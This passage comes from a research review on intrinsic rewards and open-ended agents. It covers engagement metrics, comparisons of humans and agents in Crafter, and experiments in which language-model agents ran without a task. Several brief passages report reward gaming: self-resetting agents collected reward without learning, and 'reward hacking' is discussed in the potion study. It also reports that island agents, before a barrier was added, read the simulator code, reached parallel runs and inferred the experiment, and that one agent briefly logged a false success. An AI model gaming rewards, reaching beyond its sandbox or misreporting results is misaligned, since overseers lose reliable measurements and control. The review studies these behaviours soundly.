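| Task reward only | 0.668 ± 0.135 | 0.871 ± 0.094 |
| Reactivity, novelty, agency | 0 | 0.628 ± 0.407 |
| Agency, novelty, reactivity | 0 | 0 |
| Equal weights | 0 | 0 |

The gains over task reward alone are small. L-SHADE's lead in DoorKey is about 1.5 times its standard error, and CMA-ES's lead in KeyCorridor is smaller than its standard error. The study did no significance tests, and the ten test seeds included the one used in the search. In KeyCorridor, the search never improved on the best score from its first generation. The schedules from DE and L-SHADE failed completely on seven of the ten seeds.

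Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba concludes that changing the weights over time matters, because equal weights failed. But the search could also adjust the overall size of the weights, which could explain much of the difference, and the study did not search for the best constant weights. The agency and reactivity rewards never fade, and if both have a weight of 1, an agent that keeps moving beside the goal earns nearly 0.006 per step, or up to about 0.6 in discounted return, without finishing the task.

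### Whether the order carries over

In both mazes, all the evolved schedules began with novelty as the largest weight, and none followed the developmental order. In DoorKey, three also ended with novelty as the largest weight, while L-SHADE's switched to reactivity in the final third of training. In KeyCorridor, the CMA-ES and xNES schedules moved from novelty to reactivity, while the DE and L-SHADE schedules kept novelty as the largest weight.

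Giving novelty a large weight late in training may also have little effect. After 10,000 visits to a state, a novelty weight of 1 adds 0.00003 to the reward, compared with 0.003 for agency at the same weight. The agent may then finish training on something close to the task reward alone.

The study never tested whether a schedule evolved in one maze works in the other. Only the hand-written schedules ran in both, and the one that began with reactivity averaged 0.628 in KeyCorridor and zero in DoorKey. Agent57's preferences also varied across Atari games, which is further evidence against a universal order. Results from two similar mazes can't show that starting with novelty is a general rule, though it is plausible when an agent knows nothing about its surroundings.

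A method that adjusts the weights during training needs a way to tell whether the current weights are working, though it doesn't need a universal order. Agent57, the learned intrinsic rewards and the evolved schedules all use task return for this, which an agent with no final task doesn't have. Such an agent also has no goal location, which the reactivity reward requires.

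## How sustained engagement is measured

When an agent has no final task, its designer can't use task return to check whether the reward keeps the agent learning. Intrinsic reward, which the training software already records, is an unreliable substitute because it can be high when the agent is learning nothing and low when it has just learned a great deal.

### Why the collected reward proves little

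In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, agents that could reset their own needs collected nearly all the available satiation reward, but almost none learned the task. Rewards that fade, such as curiosity rewards, are even harder to interpret. A low curiosity reward can mean that the agent has mastered its surroundings or that it never leaves a familiar corner, and a high one can come from a discovery or from a screen showing random noise.

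An agent can earn more total reward than another while learning less. Viteri and colleagues describe an environment with four unknown yes-or-no facts, and so 16 equally likely possibilities. The agent can either learn all four facts at once or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. Suppose its reward is the total change in the probabilities it assigns to the 16 possibilities. Each fact learned separately rules out half of the remaining possibilities and earns 1, so learning three this way earns 3, while learning all four at once earns 1.875.

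Some studies still use the collected reward as their main score. *Bridging Values and Behavior* (2026) gives agents sets of personal values and has a language model judge how well their actions serve those values. It also counts how many different types of action each agent takes. This can reveal agents that repeat a simple rewarding loop, but not agents that vary their actions without learning anything.

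### Coverage and achievements

State coverage is the share of places or observations that an agent has reached. Kayal and colleagues recorded both in MiniGrid. They expressed coverage of observations as a fraction of the highest coverage that any of their intrinsic rewards achieved, so a full score doesn't mean that the agent has seen everything. Coverage would also count the lock as done when the agent first reached it, and it stops rising once the agent has been everywhere.

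A list of achievements comes closer to measuring what an agent can do. Craftax-Classic, a version of the survival game Crafter, has 22, from collecting wood to mining diamonds. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) adds up the success rates on this list to compare agents that never received a task reward. In *CODE-SHARP*, Bornemann, Amadori and Cully (2026) trained agents only on skills that a language model had invented. Their median success rate across the 22 achievements was 94.8%, so about half the list can no longer distinguish a good agent from a better one. A few achievements are still hard. The average success rate was 67.2%, and the rate for mining diamonds was only 16%. An agent also gets no credit for abilities that the list leaves out.

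Adding up achievements can hide large differences in skill. *Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two training programmes in the full version of Craftax, which has 67 achievements. The average scores were almost identical, at 43.9 and 44.0, but agents from the first programme defeated a gnome warrior in 15.1% of episodes, compared with 1.6% for the second.

### New behaviours, unseen tasks and old skills

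Researchers can also measure novelty over time without a fixed list. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares each frame of a simulation with all earlier frames and subtracts the greatest similarity from 1. If the closest earlier frame has a similarity of 0.93, the score is 0.07. Unlike a list, this method can't run out of items, but it measures only how different the simulation looks, so a high score doesn't show that anything in it has learned.

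Counts of a behaviour need to be compared with the number expected by chance. Metoyer labelled agents as heavy tamperers if they used the reset action more than five times per episode. An agent acting at random would use it about 91 times in a full-length DoorKey episode, so the label mostly reflected episode length.

Testing agents on unseen tasks shows whether they can use what they have learned. In a longer experiment, Bornemann and colleagues trained agents for 2 billion steps on about 90 invented skills, then tested them on four tasks they had not trained on. The agents scored 50.5 overall, compared with 47.9 for agents that had trained on the game's own rewards and then practised each task. A language model planned which skill the agents should use and when, so the score partly reflects its planning. The researchers also repeated the test using only the skills discovered by earlier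 points in training. Scores rose as the number of skills grew, which is better evidence of continued learning than a single final result.

Tests of new abilities can miss the loss of old ones. *MEAL* (2025) trained agents on 100 tasks in sequence, and their performance gradually declined as the number of tasks grew. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes forgetting from loss of plasticity, in which past training makes an agent less able to learn. An agent can score perfectly on retention by no longer learning, so a test has to measure both retention and new learning. Performance on old tasks can also drop sharply when a new one begins and recover later, so the result can depend on when the agent is tested.

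### Entropy, information gain and empowerment

Three general measures of engagement work without a list of tasks. The first is the entropy of the states an agent has visited. An agent that spends half its time at the lock and a quarter each at the dispenser and the puzzle has an entropy of 1.5 bits, out of a possible 2. Entropy measures how varied the agent's experience is, but an hour of failure at the puzzle counts as much as an hour of useful practice.

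Information gain is the reduction in the agent's uncertainty about how its environment works. If a combination lock has eight equally likely codes, the agent's uncertainty is 3 bits. A clue that leaves two possible codes provides 2 bits of information. Once the agent knows the code, information gain doesn't measure how much faster the agent gets at entering it.

Empowerment measures how much the agent's actions can influence what happens next. It is the largest amount of information that an action A can carry about the next state S′ from the current state s:

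empowerment(s) = max I(A; S′ | s),

where the maximum runs over all ways of choosing actions at random. If four moves lead to four different places, empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If walls block two of the moves and leave the agent where it is, only three results are possible, and empowerment falls to log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. At the puzzle it is zero, because every attempt ends the same way.

The agent's empowerment at the lock rises with its skill. Suppose it can try the lock or leave it alone. A beginner's empowerment is about 0.005 bits, because the lock almost always stays shut whatever the agent does. Empowerment rises to 0.32 bits when half the tries succeed and to 1 bit when the agent can open the lock at will. It then stays at 1 bit, so rewarding empowerment would give the agent no reason to move on. At the dispenser, empowerment is 1 bit from the first use.

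Belikov notes that empowerment, strictly defined, depends on the state, the environment and the available actions, not on the agent's policy. An agent beside a light switch has 1 bit of empowerment even if it never touches the switch. Some researchers therefore measure the influence of the agent's actual choices. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) combines empowerment with information gain, because an agent needs an accurate model of its environment to work out its influence.

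### Early comparisons with human play

In *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) calculated all three measures from recordings of agents instead of training a new agent for each measure. The recordings covered 2.1 billion steps, with seven agents in each of three Atari games and five in Minecraft. To compare the agents with people, they shrank every image to 8 × 8 pixels with four levels of brightness. They defined similarity as the number of distinct images that both had seen, divided by the number that either had seen. If a person saw 100 distinct images and an agent saw 300, with 50 in common, the similarity was 50/350, or 14%.

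| Correlation with | Entropy | Information gain | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to people | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Task reward | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.41 |

Entropy and information gain tracked human play more closely than task reward, which had a correlation of 0.67 with similarity to human play. But an agent that sees a wider variety of images has higher entropy and also more chances to match a person's images. One agent in each game did nothing and scored lowest on every measure, which strengthens any correlation. In Minecraft, the random agent had the highest entropy and information gain, probably because moving the camera alone produces many different images. Similarity also ignores the order of events, and it did not exceed 3.5% in any game.

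### People and agents in Crafter

*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared people and agents in a slightly simplified version of Crafter, a game in which players gather materials, build tools, fight creatures and keep themselves fed and rested. When a player's health runs out, a new episode begins on a new map.

The researchers analysed data from 24 adults and 26 children aged eight or older. They had recruited 51 children, but the game was too hard for the younger ones. They also excluded anyone who did not finish an episode or was distracted or helped too much by onlookers. Participants watched a short video about the controls, then played for up to 20 minutes with no instructions about goals and no visible score.

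The agents trained for a million steps, with 13 seeds for each of three rewards. One was NovelD's bonus for entering new territory, and another, called APT, rewarded state entropy. The third was a task reward of 1 for each achievement the agent unlocked for the first time in an episode, plus or minus 0.1 for changes in health. Other agents acted at random. The study used five exploration scores:

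| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Mean achievement | Average share of achievements unlocked per episode |
| Map coverage | Average share of the map visited per episode |
| Overall achievement | Share of achievements unlocked at least once |
| Breadth | Achievements unlocked level by level, up to the first incomplete level |
| Depth | How far along the chain of prerequisites the player got |

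On average, adults scored higher than both kinds of intrinsically rewarded agent on all five measures, and higher than children on all but breadth. Agents with the task reward beat the intrinsically rewarded agents on most measures and roughly matched adults on mean achievement, the measure closest to their reward. Agents needed more than 100 times as many steps as people to reach similar performance. Prior knowledge probably accounts for some of this gap, since 54% of the adults and 77% of the children had played Minecraft, which Crafter resembles.

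To calculate the three general measures, the researchers defined a state by what the player was facing, what they were carrying and any improvement in their condition, leaving out ordinary movement. Among people, the achievement-based scores correlated positively with entropy and empowerment but not with information gain. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that a player can gain a lot of information by trying every action everywhere, even though most actions do nothing.

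In both people and agents, entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising steadily. The researchers conclude that variety may be the more useful guide early in exploration, and control later. APT's reward encouraged high entropy, but the agent did not reach it and scored below the other trained agents on all three measures. APT measured entropy in a learned summary of its observations, which may not have matched the researchers' definition of a state.

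The study also recorded what players said to themselves. Among ten children who talked enough to analyse, those who more often named goals, such as "I need meat!", unlocked more achievements per episode (a correlation of 0.8). Neither asking questions nor anything the adults said showed this relationship. The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory.

### Why the correlations don't reveal motives

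A player trying to make tools will raise both entropy and empowerment without seeking either. A new pickaxe raises entropy because a state includes what the player is carrying, so every later situation counts as new. It also raises empowerment by letting the player affect more of the world. Both measures may therefore correlate with achievements because achievements raise them.

Playing time could produce the same pattern. Entropy, empowerment and the number of achievements ever unlocked all build up over a person's whole session, while information gain is averaged per action and falls as players repeat themselves. People who kept playing longer would tend to score higher on everything except information gain, whatever their motives. Matusch and colleagues used total information gain, which may explain why it correlated strongly with human play in their study.

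The formulas could also explain why entropy plateaus early. If a player divides their time evenly among n states, entropy is log₂ n, so going from 10 states to 1,000 only triples it, from 3.3 bits to 10. The study's empowerment score is a sum over states, so if each new state adds about the same amount, the same increase in states multiplies empowerment by 100. A player who discovered new states at a constant rate would therefore show a plateau in entropy and a steady rise in empowerment, even if what they were seeking never changed.

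To find out what drives people, researchers would have to change the game, for example by offering one area with more variety and another with more control, and see which area players chose.

### What a convincing long-run test needs

A test of sustained engagement must run well past the point where the reward fades. With 100 states and a count bonus of 1/√N, the average bonus can stay above 0.01 per step for up to 4 million steps. Meinert and colleagues add that the agent should have one continuous life. Resets can refill resources or rescue a stuck agent, and a designer who tunes settings over complete lifetimes uses information that an agent with one life could not have.

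The test also needs many seeds. In one group of three identical training runs by Zhu and colleagues, agents defeated a warrior in 0%, 1.8% and 24.6% of episodes. If a method works in half of all runs, three runs will all fail one time in eight. Testing each trained agent for longer doesn't solve this, because the differences come from training.

Two control groups help show what the intrinsic reward contributes. A task-only control keeps the same task reward but has no intrinsic reward, so it has no reward at all if there is no task. Zhu and colleagues' agents scored 46.7 with a full training programme, but agents with only the game's reward still scored 41.9. A once-per-episode control rewards the same events only the first time they occur in each episode, which shows whether making the reward available again adds anything.

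Researchers should also commit to their predictions in advance, as Metoyer did, because five scores, three measures and two age groups give 30 possible correlations. Even if nothing were related, one or two of these would probably look significant by chance.

Finally, the list of possible behaviours must not fill up, or an agent that is still learning will look as if it has stopped. Even with an endless list, an agent meets Zhu and Van Roy's standard only if it can keep learning things that improve its performance.

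### How current benchmarks compare

Recent tests each meet some of these demands:

| Test | Length | Repetition | Room for new behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bornemann and colleagues, long run | 2 billion steps | 3 runs | Growing list of skills, but four fixed test tasks |
| Zhu and colleagues | 2 billion steps | 3 runs per group | 67 achievements, 9 of which no agent reached |
| *OpenKAGE* | 30 days of game time | 10 runs of three agents, all in one world | Growing library of skills |
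| *BuilderBench* | As long as the agent chooses | 1 seed for language models | 51 tasks, with more to come |

Agents still have a lot of room to improve on the full version of Craftax. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) reports that its agents never achieved many of the goals across five seeds. But researchers can't use a goal that no agent reaches to tell which reward works better.

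*OpenKAGE* (2026) gives its language-model agents no task and compares them with a control group that has only the planner. Of 30 agents in each group, 24 made diamond tools with the full system and 16 with the planner alone. The number of skills available to each agent grew almost linearly, reaching about 132 by day 30. However, a skill counts as successful if its program runs without an error, even if it does nothing useful.

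*BuilderBench* (Ghugare, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2025) has a simulated robot build structures from blocks. To balance two blocks side by side on a single one, for instance, the robot has to turn the bottom block by 45 degrees so that its diagonal supports both. The researchers argue that no agent could memorise every possible structure in advance. But each task comes with a target, so the benchmark tests how well agents learn assigned tasks, not whether they would find something to learn on their own.

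*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives agents games without instructions and compares the number of actions they need with the number people need on their first attempt. The efficiency score for a level depends on the square of the ratio between the two, so an agent that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline gets a quarter of the credit (*Schema*, 2026). This rewards fast learning, but each game ends after a fixed number of levels. *Explore Before You Solve* (2026) finds all 25 public games within reach of simple strategies that don't explore intelligently. The other 110 games are private, so they are harder to prepare for.

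Other benchmarks are better suited to long runs. In *Forager* (2026), the agent sees only part of a never-ending world, which uses a constant amount of computer memory. Agents there gradually lose the ability to learn, and helping them keep track of what they can't currently see counters this better than the usual remedies. Long runs need not take much computing either, since a single graphics processor completed *MEAL*'s 10 billion steps in about four hours.

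## What language-model agents do when no reward is set

In 2025 and 2026, several research groups ran already trained language models without a task or reward and observed what they did. Each agent was a language model run in a loop by software. The software sent the model a text describing its situation, carried out the action the model wrote in reply, and added the result to the text.

Language-model agents learn differently from the agents in earlier sections because the model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay fixed while the agent runs. The agent can use whatever is still in its current session, but to remember anything for longer, it has to write it to a file and read it again later. It has no value estimates to update and receives no novelty bonus. Any tendency to explore or repeat itself comes from the model's training and from the prompt, the instructions it receives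 at the start.

Training doesn't necessarily encourage language-model agents to explore. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) notes that developers usually optimise agents to finish a given task in few interactions. It found that agents often missed details of their environment, mainly because they had too little incentive to look for them.

### Thirty hours on an island

The longest-running of these experiments is *Is this machine playing?*, which a group at MIT published in October 2026. It gave coding assistants control of a body on a simulated island. The island has platforms of different heights, the tallest of which is called the Spire. It also has twelve cubes, a rock and a ring, which the agent can carry, place and throw. If the rock lands hard enough, extra cubes appear. The agent perceives the island only as a list of objects with their positions and shapes.

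Thirteen agents using Claude Opus 4.7 each spent 30 hours there, starting from the same state. The first message they received was just "Begin". Every hour, the software cleared the session and restored the island but kept the agent's files. These included one file for events and one for knowledge and techniques, and the agent could add its own notes and programs. Another file described the agent as naturally curious, easily bored and fond of exploring and learning. The researchers cut the agents off from the internet and the simulator's code. In early trials without this barrier, agents read the code, interacted with parallel runs and worked out that they were in an experiment.

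The agents climbed, built towers, invented sports and tested the island's physics. Eight of the 13 reached the top of the Spire, some within a few hours and one only in its last hour. Agent 9 reached the top early, discovered how to make cubes with the rock and spelled its name with 31 of them. It later tried basketball and bowling, and measured how jumping affects a throw. From hour 15 to the end it mostly laid patterns on the ground, a different one each hour, including a star, an octagon and several constellations.

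Agent 12 began drawing in its second hour and made a new figure every hour until the end. At the start of a session it checked a list of its earlier figures and chose a shape that wasn't there. The list worked much like the archive in novelty search. It ensured that each picture was new, but didn't ensure that the agent learned a new skill, because every picture used the same twelve cubes and the same few commands. The agent did still learn, and by hour 19 it had written a program that laid out a Christmas tree, steered around cubes already in place and recovered from failed placements.

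The researchers also counted how many distinct activities each agent had tried over time. This count can't show whether the agents would have kept finding new things to do, because the labelling scheme had only 25 activities and the total had to level off. Building a second constellation, or finding a better way to build one, did not raise the count. The agents' memory files grew at a roughly steady rate, but the new entries could have been about familiar activities.

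Some agents also spent time doing nothing. After finishing a spiral galaxy in hour 17, agent 9 wrote that it was resting on its edge, then answered successive prompts with only a full stop.

### Differences between models

Ten agents using other models, five with GPT-5.5 and five with Kimi K2.6, did much less on the same island with the same character description. Only one GPT-5.5 agent reported building a tower, no Kimi agent reported laying a pattern, and only one of the ten reported reaching the Spire. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more time editing files and resting. Each model also ran in its own company's coding software, which may account for part of the difference.

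The researchers compared three Claude models over ten hours on four signs of play: self-imposed rules, varied repetition, make-believe and loosely held goals. Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as Haiku 4.5 on each, with Sonnet 4.5 in between. Another Claude model assigned the scores without being told which model was which. Each score is a sum over all the playful episodes in a run, so it reflects both how often and how elaborately an agent played.

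### What the agents had learned

To find out whether the agents had gained any ability, the researchers gave them four one-hour tests and compared them with 13 new agents whose memory files were empty.

| Test | After 30 hours on the island | New agents |
|---|---|---|
| Build towers five blocks high | 8 of 13 built more than two; the most was 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the most was 6 |
| Put objects on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
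| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest possible tower | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The island starts with only enough cubes for two five-cube towers, so an agent that builds more must know how to make cubes with the rock. A single tall tower may need only skills that an agent can pick up during the test.

Both groups used the same model weights, so any advantage had to come from the files. The researchers confirmed this by deleting every mention of one piece of knowledge from an agent's memory, then running the edited and original versions five times on each test. Without its notes on making cubes, agent 2 built an average of two towers instead of six, and its other scores did not change.

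A language model had written the simulator's code so that thrown objects keep part of the thrower's speed, which nobody had asked for. Six agents discovered that they could use this by throwing while jumping, which the researchers had not known was possible. After Agent 1 lost its notes on these throws, it took 19 minutes to get a block onto the Spire, up from 60 seconds. But it put more objects there in the other test, apparently because it went back to placing them by hand.

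The deletions are strong evidence that the skills were stored in the notes, though only for the three agents the researchers had selected. The comparison with new agents is weaker evidence about the value of free play, because no other group spent 30 hours practising assigned tasks or following a plan for exploring the island. The agents might have learned as much or more from either of those.

### False beliefs in the notes

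Written memory can also preserve mistakes. Two of the experienced agents built towers only four blocks high in the last test, lower than any new agent's. Agent 7, one of the weakest builders, had noted that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that throwing worked better. When the researchers deleted this note, the agent's towers became significantly taller.

Agent 12 had recorded as verified that a jump lifts the body by only about two centimetres, and had advised itself not to waste time on climbing. This note discouraged attempts that could have proved it wrong, since other agents climbed by combining a jump with a move. Agent 12 never got onto a platform in its 30 hours or in the tests. A Q-learning agent can underestimate an action in the same way, but if it sometimes acts at random, it will try the action again and correct its estimate.

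An agent that sets its own goals also has to judge whether it has achieved them. Agent 10 recorded that it had juggled two blocks for ten cycles, and built a monument to the feat. It then tried 50 cycles, and its program reported success in 2.4 seconds. A single throw alone takes about 2.6 seconds to come down, so the agent realised it had mostly been grabbing the blocks again just after letting go. It cancelled the record and started again under stricter rules. The agent caught this error because the timing was physically impossible, but a less obvious one could have stayed in its memory.

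### How much came from the software

During the 30-hour runs, Claude often ended its turn as if it had finished, and each time the software replied, "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." The study had no runs without this message, so how long an agent would have continued on its own is unknown.

The prompting probably contributed to some discoveries. In the tower test, one new agent said it had met its goal with two towers, the most it thought possible. It kept trying things, noticed that the rock had produced an extra cube, and finished with at least five towers.

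Without the hourly resets, the agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. Each reset helped the agent by removing the earlier conversation, tidying the island and restoring all the objects, including any it had thrown into the sea. The software also prompted the agent to update its memory just before each reset.

Describing the agent as curious seems to have mattered less. The researchers ran five more Claude agents without that description and with a shorter prompt, and saw no clear difference in the agents' range of activities. But these agents still had the memory files, the resets and the messages telling them to continue.

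Prompting alone does not produce varied behaviour, since the GPT-5.5 and Kimi agents received the same messages. Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) provide further evidence in *Read and Ignore*. They gave ten models, many of them small or old, a folder of files modelled on public-service work, such as a city's budget proposals. The prompt was "Do what you want" or something similarly open. Each agent could take up to 50 turns and stop at any time.

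The agents read the records in 96.9% of these runs but produced a file or set themselves a task in only 18.7%. In 80.3%, they wrote nothing and continued until they reached the limit. In about a third of runs they stated that they needed an instruction, although they had no way to ask for one. When the prompt asked for a short summary of the files, they produced something in 86.0% of runs.

Models again differed widely. The share of open-ended runs that produced something ranged from zero for Gemma 3 12B to 90% for Apertus 8B, but in about half of its runs Apertus wrote only generic filler. Claude Sonnet 4 produced something in 32% of runs, and typically read each file once, wrote one summary and stopped. These agents had far less time than those on the island and no memory between runs. Their world also changed only when they wrote to it, so they could discover little by experimenting.

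*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) found more activity in an even emptier setting. Six models each had three runs of ten cycles. The agents could save notes and message a human operator, but had no other environment to act on. After every cycle, the software restarted the model and passed on its last note. The prompt described the agent as designed for continuous exploration and free to do what it wanted.

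GPT-5 and o3 started projects in all their runs. One o3 agent designed a search algorithm based on ants that mark bad routes, then wrote a simulation it could not run. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote about its own nature in all three of its runs. Other agents experimented on themselves. One Gemini 2.5 Pro agent predicted its own next action, got it wrong and revised the experiment. Ten cycles are too few to show whether such projects would have continued to develop. The agents also had nothing outside the text to test their ideas against, so they could easily mistake a plausible result for a real one.

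### Agents that repeat their tasks

*LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025) describes an agent that had to propose a task for itself before each run. It then solved the task by writing and running code, and could save a summary for later runs. The agent used Qwen3-4B, a very small model by current standards, and its prompt encouraged it to be curious.

The agent solved the tasks it set itself well but often chose the same ones again. Sometimes it failed to record that it had finished a task, or saved the result without saying what the task had been. In both cases, the agent had no reason to avoid the task on its next run. It chose the most varied tasks when the researchers encouraged it to record the task, the action and the outcome together. An agent rewarded only once for each goal needs a lasting record for the same reason.

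Even with a good record, an agent may choose unambitious tasks. Without human feedback, the agent wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs that test for square numbers. Nachkov and colleagues point out that such exercises are common in the model's training data. The agent looked at the files around it only when the prompt encouraged exploration, and then it often reread the same ones. When a person asked for something more novel, the next task improved, but the agent did not save the advice and soon lost it.

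Nachkov and colleagues explain how agents can come to repeat tasks, but they don't report how often this happens or any comparison with larger models.

### Choosing potions

Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*. They turned the students' potion-brewing game into text and ran it 50 times with each of five models. Four were general models, and the fifth, Centaur, had extra training on psychology experiments. As before, players chose potions freely and then took an unannounced test on all six. The table shows averages.

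| Player | Success while choosing freely | Success in the test | Turns repeating the previous potion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 93% |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 35% |

GPT-5 and Qwen3 usually found one recipe and kept using it. Their median test score was 17%, the score a player would get by knowing exactly one of the six recipes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also stayed with one potion but usually didn't find its recipe. In every run, its most frequent choice was the first potion on the list.

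Gemini 2.5 Pro learned nearly all the recipes and repeated potions about as often as people did. It was also the only general model that sometimes worked through all six potions in a regular cycle, as many people did. Its runs were still more alike than the human ones.

Molinaro and colleagues call the behaviour of GPT-5 and Qwen3 reward hacking. The term seems too strong, because the instructions explained how potions work without asking the player to learn every recipe. An agent that treats each full flask as a reward has no reason to try anything else, just as an agent that maximises task reward stays at the dispenser. Some of the students also kept making potions they already knew.

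The results depended partly on the set-up. GPT-5 used minimal reasoning in the main experiment. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised its test score from 22% to 32% and Qwen3's from 19% to 38%, both still well below the human average. Asking models to act like student participants changed little. When acrobatic moves replaced the potions, Claude's success while choosing freely rose from 7% to 45%, although the game's structure was the same. Results from a single version of a task therefore don't reliably predict how a model will choose goals elsewhere. For example, GPT-5 had started varied projects in Szeider's experiment.

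The researchers also had a newer model, GPT-5.4, play the students' version through a web browser. It repeated the previous potion on 84% of turns, whether or not the recipe had worked, and scored 18% in the test. Trouble reading or using the web page may have contributed. Neither this result nor the narrow range of the GPT-5.5 agents on the island suggests that newer models automatically explore more widely. But both tests involve models from one company, and all the models in these studies now have more capable successors.

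A second game measured how long players stick with a goal after a better one appears. Players filled nets with one kind of sea animal at a time and lost their progress if they switched. People persisted longer than was optimal, and GPT-5 persisted longer still. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in only 10 of 40 runs, once in each of those 10. Gemini 2.5 Pro again behaved much like people, although the human data were public and may have been in its training data.

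### Language models as judges of what is interesting

A language model can also help an open-ended agent without controlling it, by judging which new tasks are worth learning. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) uses language models to propose tasks, write the code for their environments and filter out uninteresting ones. Models may have learned what humans find interesting from their training text, so the filter could reject trivial novelties, such as counting to a higher number, without a hand-written rule for each one.

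Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Interest*, tested this assumption on mathematics problems. They asked 63 people and 12 language models to rate problems from a set of 18 for interest and difficulty, on a scale from 0 to 100. The models' ratings accounted for between 48% and 78% of the variation in people's average interest ratings. When the researchers split the people into two random groups, one group's averages accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's. The best models therefore predicted people's average ratings about as well as another group of people did.

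The models were worse at reproducing the range of human opinion. Mishra and colleagues measured how far, on average, a set of ratings would have to move to match the human ones. The distance was 9.5 points between two halves of the human group, 12.4 for the small model Mistral 7B and 21.2 for GPT-5. Pooling a few different models reduced the distance to about 9. An open-ended system that relies on a single model to judge tasks may keep choosing ones that suit one narrow taste.

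Difficulty also accounted for at least 90% of the variation in the reasoning models' interest ratings, compared with an average of 47% for individual people. A designer who used such a model to choose tasks could end up favoring hard ones, which would bring back the convoluted exercises seen when language models wrote problems for their own training. The models' reasons for finding a problem interesting matched people's only weakly.

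People enjoyed some of the problems that models wrote, after the researchers had removed the invalid ones by hand. But ratings of single contest problems fall far short of what an open-ended agent needs. Its judge must account for what the agent can already do and which tasks would prepare it for others, and a task that people find fascinating may teach the agent nothing.

Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel tested a model's advice more directly in Craftax by measuring what agents learned. They found the advice most useful for reaching difficult targets.
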